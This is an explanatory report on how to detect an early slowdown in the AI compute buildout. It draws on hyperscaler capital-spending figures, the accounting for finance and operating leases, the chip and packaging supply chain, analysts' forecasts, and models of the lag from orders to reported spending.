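# Leading indicators of a slowdown in the AI compute buildout

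## What the AI compute buildout is and what would count as a slowdown

The AI compute buildout is the purchase and installation of the chips, servers and data centers that companies use to train and run AI models. It took off in 2023, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that spending on the buildout is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output.

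Nobody knows how long spending on that scale can keep growing, and a cut may show up in company accounts only after the orders behind it have dropped. Anyone who wants earlier notice has to piece it together from public data on what the large cloud companies plan to spend, what AI developers earn, which contracts and loans support the construction, and how much work the chip factories have booked. A leading indicator is a data series that tends to turn before the one economists want to predict.

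### From a lab's customer to a running data center

Five companies, known as hyperscalers, buy most AI chips: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI estimates that they owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Smaller companies known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, also buy AI chips, often with borrowed money, and rent them out. AI labs like OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most advanced models, mostly rent the chips they use.

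OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped labs together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, ordinary cloud customers and tasks such as ranking posts and advertisements, so a slowdown could start outside these labs.

Software companies and other customers pay Anthropic to use its model, Claude. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that no customer exceeded 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that the five largest made up about 25%. A lab like Anthropic pays much of its revenue, and a good deal of its investors' money, to the cloud companies whose chips it rents. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman,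 testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* points out that the compute Anthropic buys appears in the filings of the companies that sell it, so these contracts are easier to see from the seller's side.

The cloud company orders chips once it has signed such contracts or expects to sign them. Nvidia sells most of these chips, and AMD competes with it. Google and Amazon design their own with outside partners. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists Broadcom as Google's partner and firms such as Marvell and Alchip as Amazon's.

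NVIDIA keeps much of the money it receives. NVIDIA (2026) reported a gross margin of 71.1% for the financial year that ended in January 2026, so about 29 cents of every dollar its customers paid covered the cost of the goods. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the margin on that chip alone higher, at about 80%. Of each dollar spent on a B200, roughly nine cents goes to memory, a little over three to packaging and less than three to the logic die, the silicon that does the calculating.

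None of these designers runs a chip factory. They send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For AI chips, that is mainly TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry builds circuits layer by layer on a blank disc of silicon, called a wafer, over a few months and then cuts it into dies. A "wafer start" is the moment a wafer enters production.

A logic die processes data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory dies and placing the stacks right beside the logic die. SemiWiki, an industry site, describes packages with six to eight stacks, each of 8 to 12 dies, and thousands of parallel connections to the logic die.

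Advanced packaging joins the logic and memory chips. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), the chips sit on a thin layer called an interposer, which carries the tiny wires between them. This assembly then goes onto a substrate, a base that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC's *CoWoS®* dates volume production to 2012 and a further rise in demand to the arrival of generative AI in late 2022.

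Memory and packaging are more useful indicators for outside observers than their small share of spending suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, measured by value, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. Phones and ordinary computers account for much of the remaining logic. A drop in packaging orders would therefore point fairly clearly to AI, while a drop in a foundry's total sales might have come from phones. Epoch AI also estimates that spending on components for these companies' AI chips rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, with memory accounting for roughly $20 billion of the increase.

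Manufacturers then mount the packages in servers, and the cloud company installs the servers in a building with enough power and cooling. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Installing the hardware also takes time. CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months from delivery to first income, though by the end of that year it was down to weeks. Because of these delays, fewer chips are running than have been sold. By the end of 2025 the industry had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s (an older Nvidia chip that serves as the common unit). On Epoch AI's figures, about 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take six months.

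### Three meanings of "slowdown"

People use "slowdown" to mean at least three things. First, spending can grow more slowly than before. Hyperscalers' capital expenditure (capex), the money they put into long-lived assets such as servers and buildings, has been rising by about 70% a year, so growth of 30% would be a slowdown even though spending would reach a record. Second, spending can fall from one year to the next. Third, orders can come in below earlier plans, whether or not total spending rises. For example, a cloud company might buy 100 units of packaged chips one year, tell its suppliers to prepare for 200 the next, and then order 150. Its purchases would have grown by half, but a packaging plant that had expanded to handle the 200 would have a quarter of its capacity idle.

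Economists who study recessions have long distinguished slower growth from decline. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Cyclical Indicators*, found that a phase of below-average growth came before each of the seven US recessions of 1948–80. This phase lasted two to six months before the first four recessions and eight to thirteen months before the last three. Slower growth is an imperfect warning, however, because other slowdowns passed without a recession, and Zarnowitz thought it particularly hard to tell the two kinds apart while they were happening. It would be similarly hard to tell from one quarter of slower growth in AI spending whether a decline would follow.

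There is a further complication. Chip makers sell additions to the stock of compute, and additions can stop growing while the stock is still growing quickly. Here is an example, which leaves out retired chips:

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute at year's end | 100 | 200 | 350 | 500 |
| Chips bought during the year | | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Growth in purchases | | | 50% | 0% |
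| Growth in installed compute | | 100% | 75% | 43% |

In year 3, buyers purchase as many chips as in year 2, so the chip maker's sales stop growing, but the world's installed compute still rises by 43%. In general, if the stock of compute grows at a rate *g* one year, level purchases the next year increase it by *g*/(1 + *g*), which is 43% after a year of 75% growth. To keep the stock growing at 43% in a fourth year, buyers would need about 214 units. If they bought 100 instead, chip purchases would fall by a third and installed compute would still rise by 20%.

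Falling prices widen the gap between growth in spending and growth in the installed stock. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, so the 150 units bought in year 3 would cost about 23% less than the 150 bought in year 2. Spending would fall that year, while purchases measured in computing power would stay flat and the installed stock would grow by 43%. Retirements narrow the gap, because replacing old chips takes purchases that add nothing to the stock. If a tenth of the 350 units wore out during year 3, buyers would need 185 new ones to reach 500.

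A claim that the buildout is slowing should therefore specify whether it refers to dollars, chips or installed compute, and whether the comparison is with last year or with the plan. Orders falling short of plan are probably the first of the three events to look for, because orders come before payment and installation.

### Leading, coincident and lagging indicators

The idea of sorting data by when they turn comes from research on business cycles. In the late summer of 1937, a few months into a steep US recession, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked the National Bureau of Economic Research which statistics would best show when it was ending. Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns answered in six weeks (Moore, 1979, *The Forty-second Anniversary of the Leading Indicators*). From 487 monthly and quarterly series, they picked 71 whose timing had been "tolerably consistent" at past recoveries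 (Mitchell and Burns, 1938, *Statistical Indicators of Cyclical Revivals*).

They wrote that an ideal indicator would cover half a century or more, lead every turn by the same interval and never move erratically, and that they had found no series that did all three. They offered the list as a "registering device" to help people interpret current conditions, and thought it unsafe to judge from one series or a few.

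In 1950 Geoffrey Moore sorted a revised list of economic indicators into three groups. Leading indicators, such as new orders for durable goods, tend to turn before the economy as a whole. Coincident indicators, such as industrial production, tend to turn at roughly the same time, and lagging indicators, such as manufacturers' inventories, tend to turn afterwards. Moore later tested the classification on the cycles of 1948–75, which he had not used to create it. At peaks, 89% of the timing comparisons for the leading group were leads, compared with 80% before 1938.

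Orders lead investment spending because, as Zarnowitz explains, a company must order equipment before it can install it and pay for it. At the US business cycle peaks of 1948–80, measures of investment commitments, such as orders and contracts, typically turned two to nine months before the economy did. Measures of investment spending turned between two and a half months before the economy and one month after it. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in June* (2026) still lists new orders for capital goods among the index's ten components.

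An indicator is leading only relative to a target. A hyperscaler's capex forecast leads the opening of its data centers but may well lag its chip orders. The method is also weaker when applied to AI. Mitchell and Burns could date American business cycles back to 1855, but the AI buildout has yet to go through its first downturn, so nobody can check from its own record which series turn early. The case for any of them rests on the sequence in which events have to happen and on what happened in other industries.

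### Why AI forecasters care

Training compute, the computing power used to make a model, has grown about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). They judge that neither chip production nor energy is likely to stop this growth before 2030, provided, in the case of chips, that investment continues. They name doubt about continued investment as a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. If current spending on data centers fails to produce revenue, companies may cut back sharply. Growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and progress would depend more on better algorithms. Some progress would continue, since by the estimate they cite, algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. But the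 OECD scenarios in the same report list a significant drop in AI investment among the ways that progress could stall by 2030.

It is less clear how quickly a slowdown in the buildout would affect the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, so even if the total grew more slowly, they could keep growing for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI considers a case in which the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can hardly grow faster than the industry, and sustaining fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year. A slowdown in total spending would therefore affect frontier training less in 2026 than near the end of the decade, unless it began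 with the labs' own finances, in which case it would affect them first.

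## Measuring big-cloud capital spending

Hyperscalers buy most AI chips and publish accounts every quarter, so their capital expenditure is the obvious place to look for a slowdown, but the figures are easy to misread. Between April and October 2026, for example, Microsoft lowered its capex forecast for that year by $20 billion without announcing any cancellations.

### Cash, leases and leases that have not begun

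A cloud company can get a data center in three main ways. It can pay for the land, building and servers, which is recorded as cash capex in the cash flow statement. It can take a finance lease, a long rental that accountants treat much like a purchase on credit. The full value goes onto the company's books when the lease begins, and the company pays over the following years. Or it can take an operating lease, which accountants treat more like ordinary rent and leave out of capex.

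The companies differ in how they count finance leases in the headline capex figures that executives give on earnings calls. Suppose each company began a $10 billion finance lease and repaid $500 million of it in the first year. Microsoft would add all $10 billion to its headline capex in the quarter when the lease began. Meta counts only the repayments, so it would add $500 million over the year. Alphabet and Oracle count only cash purchases, so they would add nothing. Epoch AI, which documents these practices, notes that Microsoft also counts equipment it has received but not yet paid for.

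Microsoft discloses enough to check this. For April to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion, with $35.8 billion of cash purchases and $5.6 billion of finance leases. For the next quarter, AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a summary of the company's earnings call, gives capex of $45.2 billion, but the cash purchases and finance leases add up to $46.8 billion, probably because Microsoft was paying for equipment it had counted earlier. Epoch AI found that in the second half of 2025, reported capex was instead higher than cash purchases plus leases, and Microsoft's unpaid bills for property and equipment grew by about $16 billion.

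None of these measures includes leases that companies have signed but not yet begun, which they disclose separately. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' commitments to future data center leases above $700 billion in March, not counting leases already running. Microsoft and Meta had each added nearly $50 billion in a single quarter.

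Some of these commitments will enter capex when the leases begin, but those that are operating leases never will. Meta, for example, is taking a 20% share in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a quarterly tally of cloud spending, was unsure whether even Meta's own share would appear in its capex. The other 80%, about $33 billion of construction, will not appear before the rentals start. A company that moves from buying to leasing can therefore report slower capex growth while its data centers grow as fast as before.

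### Building a consistent series

Epoch AI calculates capital spending from company filings rather than using the headline figures. US companies attach machine-readable tags to the items in their accounts. For each of the five hyperscalers, Epoch AI uses these tags to extract cash purchases of property and equipment and the value of new finance leases, then adds the two. The $10 billion lease in the example would then count as $10 billion at any of the five companies.

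Reproducing these figures requires some adjustments to the filings. Some filings give only a running total since the start of the financial year, so the latest quarter's spending is that total minus the previous one. Companies file an annual report instead of a fourth quarterly one, so fourth-quarter spending is the annual figure minus the first three quarters. Oracle's financial quarters do not match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assigns each to the calendar quarter it overlaps most. For example, it counts September to November 2025 as the fourth quarter of 2025. Meta and Oracle do not tag new finance leases directly, so Epoch AI infers them from the leased assets on the balance sheet and may miss some.

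The series still leaves out operating leases, and it includes a lot of spending unrelated to AI because the companies do not disclose AI spending separately. Amazon's capex, for example, also covers its retail business. By Fitzgerald's count, only about two-thirds of that capex in July to September 2026 went to AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' capex grew by 72% a year, or about 15% a quarter, from the second quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78% for the annual rate. When it compares capex with the cash the companies earn, it leaves out finance leases because they take little cash at signing. Cash capex alone grew by about 70% a year through early 2026, so including finance leases has made little difference to the trend so far. It could matter more if leasing keeps spreading.

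One weak new quarter barely moves a trend line through eleven quarters. To detect a slowdown, analysts would do better to compare the latest quarter with the previous one and with the same quarter a year earlier, then check whether leases or late payments explain any change.

### Totals for four, five and nine companies

The latest full set of results came out at the end of October 2026. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capex by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter, up 22% from the second quarter and 84% from a year earlier. Both rates are above Epoch AI's trend. The table combines Fitzgerald's figures with the companies' guidance, their public forecasts of 2026 spending. Microsoft's growth rate uses the $34.9 billion that Sherwood News reported for the same quarter of 2025.

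| | Capex, Jul–Sep 2026 | Growth on a year earlier | 2026 guidance in January | In July | In October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | 118% | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | 114% | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | 30% | over $140bn (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | 80% | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
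| Total | $210bn | 84% | over $640bn | $720–745bn | $720–740bn |

Microsoft's 30% growth in capital spending would count as a slowdown, although an accounting change and late deliveries explain part of it.

Published totals for the whole group vary a good deal, mostly because they cover different companies. For 2025, Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* (2026) gives $370 billion for the same four companies. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* gives nearly $500 billion for five, because it adds Oracle and new finance leases. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, tracks those five plus ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu of China. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports TrendForce's forecast that the nine will spend $957 billion in 2026, up 106%, which implies about $465 billion in 2025. That is no more than Epoch AI's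 total for five companies, most likely because TrendForce leaves out most finance leases. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) has the widest coverage, with 20 companies, and found $127 billion of capex in the second quarter of 2025.

The four US companies' guidance for 2026 totals about $730 billion at its midpoint. TrendForce's figure of $957 billion is about $225 billion higher, but it also covers Oracle and the four Chinese companies and may define capital spending differently. Epoch AI calculated in February that the five US companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 if the trend continued, and noted that the companies and analysts expected less. The four companies' combined guidance has since risen to within $30–50 billion of that figure, so the five will probably reach it once Oracle's spending is included.

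A growth rate is only meaningful if both totals come from the same series. Comparing TrendForce's total for 2026 with Apricitas's total for 2025 gives growth of 159%, much of it because TrendForce counts five more companies.

### Equipment, buildings and prices

Capex covers both servers, which last about six years, and buildings, which can last for decades. Companies can adjust the two at different speeds. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in July that if demand changed, "you just slow down" purchases of processors, which have shorter lead times. Such a cut would take time to appear in the accounts, but it should appear in equipment spending before spending on buildings.

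Microsoft is one of two hyperscalers that report their physical assets by category every quarter, and Epoch AI used these reports to see what Microsoft had been buying. In the second half of 2025, the purchase value of the physical assets Microsoft owned or held on finance leases rose by $68 billion. Computer equipment made up 57% of the increase and buildings 39%.

These percentages understate equipment's share of Microsoft's spending because they are net of retirements, and most of what Microsoft retires is old servers. Epoch AI's figures imply retirements of about $13 billion. If all of that was computer equipment, Microsoft added about $81 billion of assets in total, and equipment made up 64% of them. That is close to the two-thirds that Microsoft reported for short-lived assets in April to June, and to the roughly 65% of technical infrastructure spending that Alphabet put into servers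 and networking in the third quarter of 2026.

The short-lived share of Microsoft's capex then rose to about three-quarters in July to September. Spending on long-lived assets fell from about $14 billion to $11 billion, while spending on short-lived assets rose from about $27 billion to $34 billion. From July, more of Microsoft's building leases counted as operating leases and dropped out of capex, so the fall in long-lived spending doesn't show that it was building fewer data centers. Short-lived spending rose partly because more expensive memory and storage raised the cost of servers.

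When prices change, any company's spending can change by a different proportion than the quantity it buys. For example, suppose a cloud company buys racks of AI servers, and the price of memory doubles in year 2 and then falls.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory in each rack | $1.0m | $2.0m | $1.2m |
| Everything else in each rack | $3.0m | $3.3m | $3.3m |
| Price of a rack | $4.0m | $5.3m | $4.5m |
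| Racks bought | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| Total spending | $4.0bn | $6.4bn | $6.3bn |
| Growth in racks bought | | 20% | 17% |
| Growth in spending | | 59% | –1% |

In year 2, spending grows about three times as fast as rack purchases. In year 3, spending falls slightly, and someone who tracks only spending might infer a slowdown, even though the company buys 200 more racks than in year 2.

Microsoft's forecast for 2026 resembles year 2. In April, the company forecast capex of $190 billion for the calendar year and attributed about $25 billion of it to higher component prices. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the total was up 61% on the previous year, which puts 2025 at about $118 billion. Without the $25 billion, the forecast would be $165 billion, an increase of 40%. Higher prices therefore account for about a third of the planned increase, assuming that Microsoft measured the $25 billion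 against 2025 prices.

The other three companies did not give a similar figure. If higher component prices made up the same 13% of their spending, they would account for about $74 billion of the three companies' October guidance. The three raised their guidance by only $55 billion between January and October. This comparison is rough because they may have expected some of the price increase in January, but they may have raised their guidance without planning to buy more chips.

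TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 show a similar gap. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise more than 90%, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, while shipments grow by almost 36%. Average revenue per server would then rise by about 40%. Part of that increase comes from buyers moving to systems that fill a whole rack and do far more work than a single older server, so the price of a given amount of computing rises by less and may even fall. The balance between price and volume also differs between sellers. Dell's revenue from AI servers doubled in the quarter to July 2026, mainly because it sold more of them.

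TrendForce also mentions advance payments, which some suppliers ask for in return for securing supply. These payments can raise a buyer's spending before any extra equipment arrives.

### Reading company guidance

Guidance is more useful than reported capex for forecasting because it covers money the company has yet to spend. Outsiders can learn more from revisions to guidance, and the reasons for them, than from its level, as Microsoft's forecasts for 2026 illustrate.

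Microsoft's capex forecast fell from $190 billion in April to $175 billion in July and $170 billion in October. The forecast fell by $15 billion in July because Microsoft changed its accounting to assume that its data centers would last 25 years instead of 15. US rules generally treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, and companies often set the threshold at 75%. On that basis, a 15-year lease on a new building counts as a finance lease if the building is expected to last 15 years, but may count as an operating lease if it is expected to last 25. Hood said that the change would move more of Microsoft's future leases out of capex and that its investment plans for the year were otherwise unchanged.

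October's revision is harder to judge. 金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, explains that Microsoft had expected to receive computing capacity from outside suppliers in 2026, and that some of these contracts had slipped into the first half of 2027. The contracts affect capex presumably because Microsoft records them as finance leases. (A total that added neoclouds to the hyperscalers could count the same chips twice, once when the neocloud bought them and again when Microsoft leased them.)

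A delay like this could come from a late supplier or from a customer in no hurry. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) cites press reports that Microsoft was reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds, which might suggest that Microsoft was in no hurry. But IREN, a specialist AI cloud with a Microsoft contract, had pushed one of its revenue targets into 2027, which fits late delivery. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48% in the quarter, and Microsoft said that demand still exceeded supply. It also expected to spend more than $50 billion in the final quarter of 2026, and more again in the first half of 2027 as the late capacity arrived. Late delivery is the better explanation for now, but it would look weaker if the capacity had still not appeared in Microsoft's accounts by the middle of 2027.

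The wording of guidance matters most in autumn, when companies start to talk about the following year without giving numbers. In October 2026, Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly" in 2027, and Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more". Such phrases make a fall in 2027 unlikely, but growth could still slow sharply. Amazon could fairly describe a 25% increase as "meaningfully more", though that would be only about a fifth of its latest growth rate.

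Companies also revise their spending plans, so a single cautious statement on an earnings call is weak evidence of a slowdown. In 2025 Microsoft told investors that its capex growth would slow in the financial year ending June 2026. One quarter later, Sherwood News reported, it said that growth would be higher than the year before.

Timing also causes false signals. A finance lease enters Microsoft's capex all at once, so one large data center can make a quarter look strong and the next one look weak. SiliconANGLE reported that Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in January to March 2026, below the $34.9 billion analysts had expected. The low quarter was little evidence of a slowdown, because on the same day Microsoft forecast spending of $190 billion for the year, far above the analysts' estimate of $154.6 billion.

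Subtracting what a company has spent so far from its guidance for the year gives its implied spending for the rest of the year. Alphabet had spent about $132 billion by the end of September, so its guidance implied $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, well above the $51 billion it spent in the third. Fitzgerald's totals imply that Amazon had spent about $179 billion by September, which would leave only about $41 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly half of what it spent in the third. However, Amazon's guidance isn't directly comparable with Fitzgerald's totals, because the guidance covers cash capex and the totals include finance leases. Amazon may also overshoot its guidance. An apparent halving is therefore a reason to check the company's filing before drawing any conclusion.

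### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Investment banks forecast capex further ahead than the companies do, but they write mainly for clients, and most outsiders learn of their forecasts from the press. The UBS figures come from a Reuters article of July 17, 2026, which Read republished as *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The forecasts from JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and two research firms, Capital Economics and Entext, come from *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (文, 2026), a Chinese news article of November 27 that relies partly on other media. The article does not date each forecast or define each total, so small differences between the forecasts deserve little weight. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, provides the average of analysts' estimates.

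| Forecaster | Reported | Spending covered | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | July 2026 | Hyperscalers ($673bn in 2026) | up 25% | up 6% |
| Analysts' average (FactSet) | July 2026 | Hyperscalers, including Oracle (over $690bn in 2026) | | over $900bn |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Nine cloud companies ($957bn in 2026) | up 60%, to over $1.5tn | |
| JPMorgan | November 2026 | All AI-related capex | nearly double, to $1.4tn | quarterly growth near zero by early in the year |
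| Goldman Sachs | November 2026 | Hyperscalers | up 50%, to $1.2tn | |
| Entext | November 2026 | Hyperscalers | up about 25% | |
| Morgan Stanley | November 2026 | Cloud companies | | up 12% |
| Capital Economics | November 2026 | AI investment | | down about 10% |

Forecasts of capital spending growth in 2027 range from 25% to nearly 100%. They differ partly because they cover different companies. TrendForce includes Chinese companies, and JPMorgan's total seems to include spending beyond the hyperscalers. The forecasts were also made at different times. UBS's estimate of $673 billion for 2026 was already below what the companies planned by the end of July, and it predates their October remarks about higher spending in 2027. FactSet found that analysts had repeatedly raised their estimates as company guidance rose.

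Forecasters also make different assumptions about prices. TrendForce raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 50% to 60%, citing more expensive servers, component shortages and advance payments. If memory became cheaper in 2027, spending could fall short of that forecast even if cloud companies bought every server that TrendForce expected.

The forecasts for 2028 are closer than they look, because some describe growth from quarter to quarter and others compare whole years. If spending rose by 10% in every quarter of 2027 and then stayed level throughout 2028, the total for 2028 would still be about 15% higher than for 2027, because most of 2027 came before spending reached its peak. JPMorgan's flat quarters and Morgan Stanley's 12% growth could therefore describe much the same path. Capital Economics is the only one of these forecasters to predict a fall in annual spending, while the others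 expect slower growth from a record level. After the same rise in 2027, the 10% fall it predicts would require the average quarter of 2028 to be about 22% below the last quarter of 2027.

JPMorgan's reasons for choosing 2028 are mainly financial. It expects 151 gigawatts of new data center capacity between 2027 and 2031, at a cost of $7 trillion, and thinks the bond market is close to the limit of what it can lend. That averages $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027 alone. If both figures cover the same kinds of spending, JPMorgan expects annual spending from 2028 to 2031 to average the same as in 2027. The Chinese article adds that Alibaba may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers, and that Tencent is considering how to get more out of its AI spending in 2028.

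Analysts probably also chose 2028 because it is the first year for which companies have not signalled higher spending. They have already done so for 2027, so a forecaster who expects growth to slow sharply has to put the slowdown later. FactSet observed in July that the expected peak in growth kept moving further out. The banks' agreement on 2028 is therefore weaker evidence than if each had reached it independently. Amazon believes that AWS revenue can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would be hard to achieve if its capex stopped rising early in 2028.

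The first real test will come when the four companies give figures for their 2027 capital spending, probably in late January or February. Spending would be about $910 billion if it grew 25% from the midpoint of their 2026 guidance, and about $1.1 trillion if it grew 50%. A total near $910 billion would support UBS and Entext, unless it came from cheaper memory or another shift from finance leases to operating leases.

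## Why spending cuts show up late

A hyperscaler that cut its chip orders in January could still report record capital spending for the next two quarters, because it would be paying for chips ordered the year before. The delay depends on how long each step takes, from the decision to buy to the published accounts.

### From budget to quarterly report

A purchase begins when management approves the money. *Indicators and Stages of Investment in Plant and Equipment* (Zarnowitz, 1973) compared turning points in US investment data, mostly from the 1950s. On average, spending turned 10 to 11 months after large manufacturers' capital appropriations (top management's approvals of future projects) and 6 to 8 months after orders and construction contracts. These averages imply that orders followed approvals by roughly three months, although the gap was short and irregular at the few companies that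 reported both.

The foundry then has to make the chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that wafers for Amazon's Trainium3 chip entered production from early 2026 for a large rise in output in the second half of the year. That suggests about six months from the first wafers to finished chips in quantity, probably including packaging. As a partial check, NVIDIA (2026) reported $31.6 billion of inventory at the end of July, about four months' worth at the rate it was selling. Inventory normally includes parts and unfinished chips, so this is a rough measure of the time spent in packaging, testing and storage combined.

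Server assembly comes next. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, call this part of the chain much harder to trace because servers contain so many components. Epoch AI puts the time between a chip's sale and its first use at three to six months, which has to include assembly, delivery and installation.

NVIDIA's customers pay about two months after the sale. NVIDIA's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put the average at 51 days in January 2026, and by the end of July customers owed it about 60 days' worth of sales. Some of these customers are server makers, so a cloud company may pay for the finished server after NVIDIA has been paid.

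| Stage | Approximate time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Budget approval to order | 3 months | US companies in the 1950s |
| Wafer start to packaged chips | 6 months | Trainium3, 2026 |
| Chip sale to working server | 3–6 months | Epoch AI's range |
| Chip sale to payment | 2 months | NVIDIA, July 2026 |
| End of quarter to published results | 3–4 weeks | NVIDIA and the hyperscalers, autumn 2026 |

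The chips take six months, the servers a month or more and payment two months, so at least nine months pass between order and payment. Buyers often wait less because NVIDIA commits to buying supplies in advance. Its commitments rose from $95 billion in January 2026 to $279 billion in July, according to Hudson Labs' *nvidia q2 2027 earnings*, and to $390 billion by November, according to Schilling's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn*. Some chips are therefore probably in production before a customer orders them.

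Land, power and buildings take much longer. *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects* (Millar, Oliner and Sichel) found that planning a US commercial building took about 17 months on average between 1999 and 2010, and more than 28 months with expensive projects weighted more heavily. Construction adds to that time, and *The Facts About Time* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) found that new plants took about two years to build in most industries. The largest AI sites take less than two years in all, but a company still has to commit to a building well before it needs to order the chips.

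Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that about a third of the cost of deploying a rack of AI chips goes to land, buildings, power and cooling, so that share of spending follows their slower schedule.

### Spending as a weighted sum of past orders

Condon (1978), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, wrote an industry's spending as a weighted average of its past appropriations. The same formula works for orders:

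*S*(*t*) = *w*₁*O*(*t* – 1) + *w*₂*O*(*t* – 2) + … + *w*ₙ*O*(*t* – *n*)

Here *S*(*t*) is spending in quarter *t*, *O*(*t* – 1) is the value of orders placed one quarter earlier, and *w*₁ is the share of an order that the buyer pays for one quarter after placing it. The weights add up to 1 if nobody cancels.

Suppose buyers pay for 10% of an order after one quarter, 30% after two, 40% after three and 20% after four. The average wait is 2.7 quarters, or about eight months. Orders rise by 10 each quarter, from 70 in the last quarter of 2025 to 110 in the last quarter of 2026. In January 2027 buyers cut orders by 30%, to 77 a quarter, and keep them there.

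| Quarter | Orders | Spending | Change on previous quarter | Results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2026 | 110 | 83.0 | | late January 2027 |
| Jan–Mar 2027 | 77 | 93.0 | 12% | late April 2027 |
| Apr–Jun 2027 | 77 | 98.7 | 6% | late July 2027 |
| Jul–Sep 2027 | 77 | 94.8 | –4% | late October 2027 |
| Oct–Dec 2027 | 77 | 83.6 | –12% | late January 2028 |
| Jan–Mar 2028 | 77 | 77.0 | –8% | late April 2028 |

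Spending reaches its record in April to June, the quarter after the cut, because the reduced orders have only a tenth of the weight in that quarter's sum: 0.1 × 77 + 0.3 × 110 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 = 98.7. An attentive outsider might notice in late July that spending growth had halved. Spending first dips in July to September, and outsiders learn of the dip in late October, almost ten months after buyers cut their orders.

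Year-over-year comparisons show the cut even later. Spending in October to December 2027 is about 1% higher than a year earlier, so the first annual decline doesn't appear until late April 2028, nearly 16 months after the cut. That decline is 17%, and by then orders have been level for more than a year. *Echoes and Delays* (Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2025) finds something similar in a model of supply chains, where build times and delivery lags make the effects of a shock last longer.

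Spending on buildings can hide the fall for another quarter. Suppose the table covers only chips and servers, and buildings cost 49 in April to June 2027 and 5 more each quarter after that. Total spending would rise from 147.7 to 148.8 and then fall to 142.6, so the first decline would not appear until late January 2028.

The share of a project's cost spent in each quarter matters as much as the total build time. Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, explained US business cycles with a model in which new capital takes several periods to build. Their model spreads a project's cost evenly over four quarters, as Christiano and Todd (1996) explain in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*. With four equal shares in the example, spending would fall from 95 to 94.25 in the quarter after the cut, so the first dip would come a quarter sooner.

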